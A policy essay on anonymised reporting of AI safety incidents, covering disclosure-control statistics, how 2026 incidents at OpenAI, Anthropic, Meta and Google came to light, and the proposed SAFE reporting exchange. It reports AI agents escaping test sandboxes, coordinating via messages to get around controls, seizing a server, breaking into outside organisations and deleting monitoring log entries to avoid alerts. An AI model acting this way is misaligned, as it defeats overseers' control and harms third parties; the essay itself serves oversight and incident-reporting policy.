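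The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a region has only one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total and learn the other's.

A dominance rule is meant for cells where many firms contribute but a few supply nearly everything. It classifies a cell as unsafe if the n largest contributors together supply more than k% of the total. Offices have to choose n carefully. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms supply 50,000 and 49,000. This cell would pass a rule with n = 1 and k = 90. Yet the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest supplies at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

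The p% rule, which the handbook recommends, tests for this directly. Let X be the total and x₁ and x₂ the two largest contributions. The cell is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the total minus the two largest contributions. It is also the error the second-largest contributor makes if it subtracts its own figure from the total and treats the rest as the largest contributor's figure. The rule requires this error to be at least p% of the largest contributor's true figure.

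With p = 15, the total of 12 incidents passes. Subtracting A's six and B's three leaves three, well above 0.9, which is 15% of A's six. By subtracting its own three from the total, B can work out that A had at most nine incidents, which is 50% more than A's actual six.

The deception category fails because removing A's three incidents and B's one leaves zero, which is below the minimum of 0.45. B can subtract its own incident from the published total of four and learn that the other developers had exactly three between them. If B also knows that A was the only other company involved, it knows A's exact figure. The category would also fail the three-contributor rule. The other two categories pass both tests.

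If Cal OES leaves out only the 4, a reader can recover it by subtracting 5 and 3 from 12. Cal OES therefore has to hide a second category too, which statisticians call secondary suppression. Suppose it hides the weight thefts. Readers can then work out only that the two hidden categories add up to 7, of which A supplied four, B two and E one. The 1 left after subtracting A's and B's incidents is more than 15% of A's four, so that sum is safe, but readers now see the figure for only one of the three categories.

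American agencies do this routinely. The National Agricultural Statistics Service requires at least three contributors and also applies a dominance rule, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005). The service's staff also keep the pattern of hidden cells consistent over time, because readers could otherwise fill the gaps by combining figures from different publications.

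Offices must also keep the value of p secret. If B knew that the total had passed Cal OES's test with p = 15, B could divide its estimate of nine by 1.15 and conclude that A had at most seven incidents.

These rules exist partly to keep companies' answers accurate. sdcTools warns that a company whose figures a rival can work out may refuse to answer the next survey or, if the survey is compulsory, give inaccurate answers. An AI developer that expected B to work out its deception count would have another reason to decide that a borderline event did not qualify.

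The p% rule protects the size of a company's contribution but doesn't hide whether it contributed. This matters more for incidents than for turnover, because every mining company has some turnover, while the damaging fact for an AI company may be that it had an incident at all. If Cal OES said that five of the seven developers had reported something, a company picked at random from the seven would have a 71% chance of having had an incident. If all seven had reported, readers would know that each had an incident, however well the table hid the individual counts.

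### The former antitrust test

American competition authorities once had their own test for whether pooled data hid the companies behind it. In August 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" in which health care providers could take part in surveys of prices and pay, as WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) recounts. The concern was collusion, since hospitals that could see one another's prices might stop competing on them. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* lists the conditions:

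- A third party, such as a trade association, manages the exchange.
- The data are more than three months old.
- At least five participants supply the data behind each statistic.
- No participant supplies more than 25% of any statistic.
- Nobody taking part can discern another participant's data.

The Justice Department later applied the test outside health care, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Senior DOJ Antitrust Official Announces Withdrawal of Information Exchange Guidelines*.

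The example's total meets some of these conditions. Cal OES is a third party, and exactly five developers contributed incidents. B supplies 25%, which is just allowed, but A supplies 50%, twice the limit. For A's six incidents to be only a quarter of the total, the other developers would have to report a combined 18 instead of six. The report is due on 1 January, so it could also break the three-month condition if it included any incident from the previous November.

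The Justice Department withdrew the test in February 2023, and the FTC followed, as JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* reported. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, had explained the decision in a speech that McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises. She argued that having five participants does not guarantee safety if together they hold much of the market, that new algorithms and AI have made old data more valuable, and that using a third party to manage the exchange does not remove the harm.

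The 25% limit therefore has no official standing today, and it never concerned safety incidents. It is still a useful comparison because frontier AI is one of the most concentrated markets, and the authorities abandoned the limit for being too lenient in such markets.

### Adding random noise

An office can alter figures instead of hiding them, which lets it publish figures for a small group without merging that group into a larger one. *Statistical disclosure control and special focus groups*, a paper on European practice, describes this as a newer alternative for statistics on small groups, which carry the highest risk of disclosure.

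Differential privacy is the most rigorous version. Cal OES would add a random amount to the true total before publishing it. It would choose the typical size of that amount so that any published figure would be nearly as likely whether or not a particular incident had happened, with the rest of the year unchanged. A reader then couldn't tell with confidence from the figure whether that incident had happened.

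A privacy parameter, usually written ε, defines "nearly as likely". No published result may be more than e^ε times as probable in one version as in the other. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. Smaller values give more privacy and need more noise. In the most common method, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × s / ε

where s is the most that the hidden fact could change the total.

If the noise only has to hide a single incident, s is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The published total would then fall within 3 of the true 12 about 95% of the time, which is close enough to tell a quiet year from a bad one. But A as a whole would have much weaker protection, because the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 for one incident to e^6, or about 400, for all six of A's incidents together.

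To hide whether A had any incidents, s has to be 6, which raises the standard deviation to about 8.5 on a total of 12. The published figure would then be within 18 of the true total 95% of the time, and it would be negative about one year in fifteen. Breaking the total into types would make this worse, because the counts of 4, 5 and 3 would each need the same noise.

Cal OES would also have to fix the limit of six in advance, since choosing it after seeing the reports would reveal information about them. A developer with ten incidents would then count as having six, so the total would be too low in the years when a developer had a serious problem.

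The method works far better with more companies. If 100 developers had incidents at the same average rate, the total would be about 171, and a standard deviation of 8.5 would be only 5% of that. With seven companies, Cal OES can hide individual incidents and still publish a useful count, but it can't hide a whole company and still tell the public much.

### What readers already know

The calculations so far assume that readers know little beyond the published table and, at most, their own company's figures. An AI developer's rivals and former employees, and the reporters who cover it, often know much more.

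Readers can start by subtracting incidents that are already public. Suppose newspapers have covered all the incidents at companies B, C, D and E, and F and G have announced that they had none. Anybody can then work out that the remaining six happened at A. F and G have a good reason to announce this, because otherwise they would also be suspected of incidents they didn't have. sdcTools describes a similar problem in a cell with 100 companies, 99 of which must publish their figures because they are publicly listed. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the cell's total to find the last company's figure, even though the cell has far more than three contributors.

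A professional adviser can do the same in private. The handbook's example is a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a cell. In AI, the adviser could be a safety auditor. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027, according to The Paypers. An auditor that worked for B, C, D and E would know six of the twelve incidents.

Descriptions of incidents are even easier to match to a company than counts are. California's law requires developers to publish a frontier model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and output types, such as text or images, before releasing it. Readers can compare an anonymised account with these disclosures, as well as with the evaluations that Kolt and colleagues warned about. If the account mentions a video model released in the spring, they may find only one match.

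Large developers must also publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. If an anonymised report describes an agent deleting log entries in May, and one company tightens its rules on agents' access to monitoring logs in June, readers have a strong hint that the agent was that company's.

A victim or former employee may recognise the incident in the report. The former employee may also now work for a rival that is trying to identify the company. Removing more detail makes it harder for strangers to identify the company, but it does much less to stop someone who was there.

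New York's yearly report could add another clue, even though its thresholds are the same as California's. If New York counted 11 incidents and California counted 12 over the same period, readers would know that one incident met only California's criteria. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so the extra incident might involve a model with no New York connection. That could narrow the search to one or two companies. The two states could avoid this by coordinating what they publish, but each would give up some control over its own report.

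### What the remedies cost

Most ways of strengthening anonymity either enlarge the groups behind the published figures or make the information vaguer. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) examines how large those groups should be. It finds little that holds generally, except that more observations reduce the risk of identification and higher thresholds make the figures less useful. It also warns that high thresholds might mask new risks. A high threshold isn't available for AI developers, because if Cal OES required ten companies behind every figure, it could publish nothing about a group of seven.

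Delaying publication is the easiest remedy to apply. Readers match an anonymous account to events they remember, such as an outage or a sudden resignation, and two years later those clues are weaker. But during those two years, other developers that let their agents edit monitoring logs would keep making that mistake. By then the models involved would probably be out of date, and so would part of the lesson. Delay also doesn't change A's share of the total, which is still half.

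Cal OES could merge deception and weight theft into a single broader category of seven incidents, which would pass the p% test for the reasons given above. But the two problems need different solutions. A developer worried about deception might improve how it monitors its agents, while one worried about theft might restrict who can copy the weights. Neither could tell from a count of seven incidents of "deception or theft" whether the problem it is worried about is common.

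Pooling several years helps only if different companies have incidents in different years. If the example's figures were the same for three years, A would have 18 of the 36 incidents, still half. Pooling would also hide the trend from year to year, which may be the most useful thing a count can show. California has to report every year, so it could pool only the breakdown by type. It would need to use separate three-year periods, because if they overlapped, a reader who knew one year's figure could subtract one total from the next and work out another year's.

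Pooling reports across states would add few companies because New York's and California's laws cover nearly the same ones. It could also count the same incident twice, unless the states first compared company names in private. A lower computing threshold would bring in new companies, perhaps including some on METR's list that fall outside California's law. This is the only remedy here that would really help companies stay hidden. But if smaller developers mostly reported different kinds of failure, their incidents would enlarge the total without hiding a loss-of-control incident at a frontier developer. Readers would also find it harder to tell how the most capable models were doing.

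A composite account preserves more of the lesson. Cal OES could combine several similar incidents into one description that leaves out the dates, products and victims but explains how they happened. For example, it could say that agents with permission to edit their own logs deleted entries that would have triggered an alert. An engineer at another company could act on that information the same day.

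A composite account also needs several companies to keep each one hidden. If Cal OES combined the deception incidents at A and B, B would recognise its own part and attribute the rest to somebody else, as it did with the count. This is harder with three or more companies. Composites can also mislead. If one developer's agent had permission to edit logs and another's exploited a software bug, an account that merged them could describe a failure that never happened, and engineers could waste time trying to reproduce it. Cal OES could reduce this risk by saying which details occurred together, but each such statement would make the original incidents easier to recognise.

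Of these options, composites seem best for teaching other developers, and a single yearly total seems best for showing the public whether incidents are becoming more common. Cal OES could publish both, but it would give up the detailed breakdown by type that researchers would probably like most.

### Suspicion without proof

A company may gain something from anonymity even if readers can guess its identity, because a guess isn't proof. A newspaper can't safely report its suspicion as fact, and a customer who suspects the company still doesn't know how the failure happened. Rivals don't receive the company's logs, and a plaintiff can't use an anonymised table in court as evidence of what the company's engineers knew.

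This could be enough to change a company's decision. In the invented example from the first section, public confirmation does a company 100 units of harm. The company would still report even if every reader guessed its name, as long as those guesses did it less than 31 units of harm.

How much suspicion harms a company depends on who suspects it. A casual reader will probably forget their guess. But a reporter with a good guess knows which former employees to call, and a victim's lawyer knows which company to sue and which documents to request. An anonymised report can therefore start an investigation that identifies the company.

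The protection is also uneven. If Cal OES published a short anonymised account of each of the twelve incidents, a reader who always guessed A would be right half the time, while one who always guessed C would be right only once. C could therefore report its single incident with little risk of being recognised. A would be the least protected, although it has the most incidents to report and probably the most to teach the others.

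## How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The public learned the developer's name in every case. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law, and Mission Local reported that the law didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. The cases therefore give some idea of what makes AI companies disclose problems when American law doesn't require them to.

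The dates below come from the companies' own posts and from news reports.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | The victim noticed, then OpenAI's own alerts |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search of old records |
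| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic was gathering records for an outside reviewer |
| Meta model at one company | Before 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August | A press report |
| Google model at three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay usually came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three incidents and then six days to publish. Google took two or three months to find out and then said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks. A promise of anonymity could have shortened those six days or seven weeks, but not the months before them, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

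### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

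Once OpenAI had made the connection, a confidential channel could have saved the government a day at most. Law enforcement already had Hugging Face's complaint, though it did not name the attacker. OpenAI would probably not have stayed hidden for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence.

A channel for reporting near misses might have given several weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders shut down an internal software server after discovering that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next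 day, and the attack followed.

If a law had required OpenAI to report what it found on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July under California's 15-day deadline, a week after the attack ended. Under the 48-hour deadline that California's agencies have since recommended, it would have been due on 7 July, just before the agents got out. Even then, officials would have had only a day to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

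A confidential report might also have left out the important fact that a group of agents was cooperating to get around controls. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. They knew they had a compromised server, but they could not have reported cooperation they didn't know about.

On 6 July OpenAI confidentially told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the companies that can fix them, but no comparable routine exists for reporting a model's behaviour. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), security specialist Jacob Krell explained that when a model uses access it should never have reached, "there's no patch to issue".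 JFrog therefore learned about its flaw within a day, while other AI developers learned about the agents more than two weeks later.

### Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, except for one it had yet to reach, and published its findings on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs.

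The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Had Anthropic not told them, they would probably never have known that anything had happened or which company was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld their names from the public. Anonymity therefore protected the victims and not the developer, which had identified itself.

Anthropic had a reasonable chance of keeping the incidents from the public, yet it published them under its own name in less than a week. This is some evidence against the view that companies need anonymity before they will disclose.

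Anthropic may have had several reasons to disclose the incidents. The fault lay in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that also tested models for Meta and Google, so other people were likely to hear about it. Anthropic also had to warn the victims, who could then tell others. Going public early also let it explain how its case differed from OpenAI's. In its post, Anthropic pointed out that it had found the incidents through its own review, and that its models had reached the internet through an open connection rather than by exploiting a novel flaw.

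An anonymised notice could have prompted the same search. Anthropic needed to know that models under test had escaped onto the internet and attacked a real company, but it could check its records without knowing that the models were OpenAI's. An agency could have sent every developer that information on 21 July without naming anyone. California's yearly report would have come far too late, since the first was not due until more than five months after that.

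However, a notice that didn't name the company might have had less effect. OpenAI's announcement was international news, and Anthropic could expect customers and politicians to ask whether the same thing had happened at Anthropic. A safety team that receives a bulletin about an unidentified company may still search its records, but it might take longer than two days to do so.

Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company had agreed to an independent investigation by METR. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set it had not checked, including one that showed a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Reuters reported Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth incident on 9 September.

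The outside review therefore brought an incident to light before the reviewers had started their analysis. A company that expects someone else to go through its files has good reason to go through them properly first. Confidential reporting creates that pressure only if the recipient can check the underlying records.

In the same September post, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An aggregated table would have shown only that the count rose from three to four. Other developers would have missed the more useful correction, that fixing the test environment would not be enough to correct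 the models' behaviour.

### Reporters reached Meta and Google

The Information made Meta's case public, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The company said it was investigating an incident in which a configuration error by Irregular had given a model internet access. Irregular's spokesperson called this the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

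Meta did not name the company its model had hacked and gave few details. NPR's Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague. A company that confirms a press report reveals its name but may still tell other developers almost nothing they can use. Meta might have told a government office more in confidence, but we can't tell from its public statements. It is also unclear whether, or how soon, Meta would have disclosed the incident without the press report.

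By August, an anonymised notice would have done little to hide Meta's identity, because Anthropic had already named Irregular in its post of 30 July. If a government bulletin had then described another break-in caused by a fault in an outside evaluator's test environment, readers could have started by checking Irregular's other clients, and there cannot have been many frontier developers among them.

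Google's case is closer to confidential reporting. Irregular told Google about the three break-ins in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but decided not to make the break-ins public because, it said, they had done no damage. It compared them to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the organisations concerned. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* dates Google's public confirmation to 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal's report.

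If Google told the authorities before the Journal contacted it, a major developer gave the government information it preferred to keep from the public. Supporters of confidential reporting would predict this. It also suggests that companies might report to the government without a special scheme, at least when the victims have to be told anyway.

Google stayed silent about the incidents for less than two months. Its own staff, Irregular, three outside companies and federal officials all knew something about them, and any of them might have talked. Google had also begun to stand out as one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Reporters who had already covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had an obvious reason to ask whether Google had had one too. Google could not clear itself by announcing that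 it had had no incidents, as companies F and G could in the previous section's example.

The press also found an incident at OpenAI, which had already disclosed a good deal. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked the company in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not made public.

### Disclosures without a victim or a reporter

A company's own monitoring seems to have been the least common way for incidents to become public. OpenAI's systems raised several alerts before the Hugging Face attack, but the public heard about them only afterwards.

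One possible exception came the day before OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions no victim or journalist who forced OpenAI to disclose the incident. So companies do sometimes publish incidents that hurt nobody. But it is hard to know how voluntary this disclosure was, since Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier and reporters were already interested in AI agents.

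The British government did not need a company to report another incident, because its own testers had the evidence from the start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the testers had deliberately connected to the internet, took a series of unauthorised actions there. A government with its own testers depends less on what companies are willing to tell it, although it has direct evidence only from the tests it runs.

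### What disclosure cost the companies

Disclosure that named the company involved quickly led to official questions. By 5 August, Republican attorneys general from several states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, Reuters reported. A California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. California's Attorney General opened an investigation in September, which led to the lawsuit in November.

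Anonymised publication would have spared OpenAI little of this. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and it learned who had attacked it when OpenAI called. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on the day of OpenAI's disclosure that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability. Those questions arise because the incident had a victim, whether or not the press knows the company's name.

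Anthropic's case is different because its victims had noticed nothing. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to the company on 10 August with questions about the incidents, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, complaining that Anthropic had not released its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. Publishing under its own name brought Anthropic scrutiny that anonymity might well have prevented, since Casar could not have sent either letter if the only public information had been an entry in a yearly summary that did not name the company.

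One of Casar's unanswered questions was how many times in the past year an Anthropic model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had disclosed any of those events to a government body, an affected party or the public. A confidential reporting system that covered near misses would let officials answer such questions without a congressman having to ask, though Casar would not necessarily learn the answers.

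Casar's second letter also shows how one company's disclosure can put pressure on another to disclose. OpenAI had published its full technical report on 26 August, and Casar based new questions to Anthropic on it. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen warning signs, as OpenAI's staff had, and whether Anthropic would publish a report of comparable depth. A developer deciding how much to reveal may worry about setting a standard that its competitors must then meet, or may welcome the chance to set one.

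Meta also drew political attention, although it revealed much less. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to the company arguing that the country could not wait for a more serious incident before creating federal rules that require disclosure of frontier model tests. Meta's limited disclosure may still have given lawmakers fewer details to pursue.

### What the companies gained

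OpenAI received some credit for its openness. Anthropic commended it for publishing its account. In a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He also said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But he was not a neutral judge, because Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the investigation and receiving access to its models for cyber defence.

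A week after the first disclosure, Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and others in the AI industry to share what it had learned. Many people seem to have seen openness as something OpenAI owed them rather than something to reward.

OpenAI also chose what outsiders could examine. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate its agents' behaviour, but limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the early signs in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards and response had been. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not covered OpenAI's organisational failures. A company that comes forward voluntarily can earn credit for inviting outside reviewers while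 excluding some of the most damaging questions from their review.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR was broader. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Public comparison with OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic to go further. If so, an anonymised scheme would lose this advantage of naming companies. But the two companies may simply have had different views about outside review.

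Disclosure also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the law. In August it called on California to amend SB 53, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the stronger predecessor to SB 53.

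This proposal addresses the part of the delay that anonymity does not shorten. Better monitoring might have let Anthropic discover its incidents in April instead of July. The proposal would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI would not be the only company bearing the cost of monitoring.

These gains are hard to weigh against the drawbacks, because the letters and the lawsuit are on record but the goodwill is hard to measure. No developer here disclosed a similar incident anonymously, so there is no case for comparison. Google avoided public questions about its incidents for at least seven weeks by staying quiet, but then faced headlines that it had confirmed them only after a newspaper asked.

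### The incidents nobody can count

These cases can be studied only because they became public, so it is hard to judge how often developers succeed in keeping incidents secret. If Google was the only developer that learned of a break-in and kept it from the public, then every such attempt failed. If nine other such attempts succeeded, only one in ten failed. The known cases are consistent with both possibilities.

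In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Google's three break-ins had happened two months earlier. KQED also observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

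The search of 481 million Anthropic transcripts gives the clearest view of a developer's hidden incidents, but Anthropic ran the search itself, partly with its own model. California's lawsuit gives a partial view of hidden incidents at OpenAI. Neither source covers Meta, Google or the smaller developers.

The missing incidents probably also include a larger share of near misses than the known ones do. Krell told Muncaster that an agent's failed attempts to get past a boundary never get published, and that a confidential exchange like the proposed SAFE initiative would be most valuable for these attempts. A near miss leaves no victim for the developer to fear, so the promise to keep its name private could matter more than it did in any of the 2026 break-ins.

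## The industry's proposed exchange of confidential reports

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Krell was discussing, is the technology industry's own plan for collecting confidential reports of incidents and near misses. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack became public. The alliance published a draft for comment on 4 August through the Linux Foundation, an open-source software non-profit that now runs the alliance. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

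The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model. Companies would report what went wrong, SAFE would look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way at different companies, and it would then recommend fixes. SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments.

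### What members would report

No company would have to join, but members would agree to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- An AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

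They would also report certain near misses.

The first category would cover every break-in described in the previous section, including the attack on Hugging Face that fell below California's threshold. An incident would count even if nobody was hurt, so Google's reason for staying quiet, that its model had done no damage, would not have excused it. The draft says that a system's belief that it was in a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it". Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had offered that belief as an explanation for its own incidents.

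The draft is less clear about failures that stay inside one company. In the California example, the coding agent deleted entries from its developer's monitoring log but never touched anyone else's system. The developer would have to report the incident to SAFE only if it counted as a near miss.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the prompts, a trace of each step the agent took, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would be the agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record everything the model does. Boitano told Axios that security experts could use these records to work out which controls the industry needs. If outside experts had read such traces in early July, they might have noticed that OpenAI's agents were cooperating,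 which the company's staff missed.

They might also have had time to act. OpenAI discovered the compromised server on Sunday 5 July. If OpenAI had been a member and the event had counted as a near miss, its report would have been due four business days later, on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### When the company's name comes out

The invented case from the first section, in which Company A's agent copies files from a hospital's server, shows how the deadlines would work. Suppose the agent copies the files on Monday 3 May 2027 and Company A notices the same day. The deadlines used here are those reported by Axios and the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

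| Deadline in the draft | Date | What Company A does | Who learns its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 3 May | Tells the hospital | The hospital |
| 72 hours | 6 May | Tells customers whose data was credibly exposed | Those customers |
| Four business days | 7 May | Sends SAFE a confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | 2 June | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Probably everyone |
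| 90 days | 1 August | Gives an update on its repairs | Depends on whether the update is public |

How much anonymity the scheme offers depends on whether the 30-day report identifies the company. Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions a rule on this. But Cybersecurity Dive says the organisation itself publishes the report, and a company can hardly publish a report on its own incident without identifying itself. Unless SAFE published the report on its behalf, Company A would have about four weeks of confidentiality after telling SAFE, and the scheme would be closer to delayed disclosure than to anonymised reporting.

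Company A could avoid this if the exceptions are broad. Under the draft, the duty to publish is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could argue that almost any incident with a victim raises legal constraints. If SAFE accepted that argument, most reports might stay confidential. Otherwise, members would know on joining that an incident at their company would probably become public within a month.

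Names would matter more in SAFE's own findings, which would draw on many reports. TinyFish's unsigned critique, *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), notes that the draft lists removing identities as a design principle but hasn't yet put it into practice. This would be difficult to do well because a trace of an agent's actions may show internal server names, a customer's data and the model's own style of writing. SAFE could publish very little of such a trace without identifying the company.

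SAFE has more than 120 members, so it could conceal which bank or software company filed a report much better than California could conceal which of seven frontier developers did. But most members use AI models rather than train the most capable ones. If a finding described a large model that escaped during training, readers could narrow the source to the few members that train such models, including Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

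A member's report could also reveal problems with a model whose developer never joined. If a bank reported that an agent running on an OpenAI model had entered another firm's system, SAFE would learn of the model's failure from the bank rather than from OpenAI. Keeping the bank anonymous would not conceal OpenAI's identity, so SAFE would need a separate rule on whether to name the model. Developers might join partly to have a say in how SAFE describes such cases.

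### Who would hold the reports

The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". TinyFish objects that the reports would still go to the alliance rather than to an independent third party.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a committee of many companies may be neutral between them and still share their interest in avoiding bad publicity. The committee could also include a reporting company's competitors and customers. Capital One, Visa and BlackRock are all members, and Company A might worry more about a large customer reading its report than about a newspaper reading it. SAFE could reduce the problem by letting only a small permanent staff see the originals. It would also have to decide whether government observers could read them. If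 they could, Company A would in effect also be reporting to the government, without any promise about how officials would use the information.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who also holds a commercial pilot's licence, makes the related criticism in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that no public institution in SAFE has the role NASA has in aviation reporting. He once reported his own mistake to NASA after misunderstanding a radio call and clipping restricted airspace. He did so because NASA is a public body that had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the matter.

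His second concern is who decides what to publish. The draft anticipates that SAFE will eventually publish some findings, subject to safety considerations, and Accascina fears that companies will cite safety to withhold findings that embarrass them. He proposes that individual reports stay confidential and the lessons become public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone that publication was unsafe. He argues that secrecy would eventually hurt the members too, because developers outside the alliance would keep making mistakes that the members already understood.

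The Linux Foundation envisages that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use. This would spread the lessons widely, but it would weaken one reason to contribute, because a company could benefit from others' reports without submitting its own. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed, only developers that submitted reports would receive any. SAFE could give members the findings a few weeks early, but others exposed to the same fault would have to wait for them.

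### The companies that have not joined

The alliance began on 27 July with roughly two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members, according to the alliance's website. These are the four developers whose models are known to have broken into other organisations' systems in 2026. SAFE could still learn about some of their models' failures from companies that use the models, but not about failures in the developers' own tests, where the 2026 break-ins happened.

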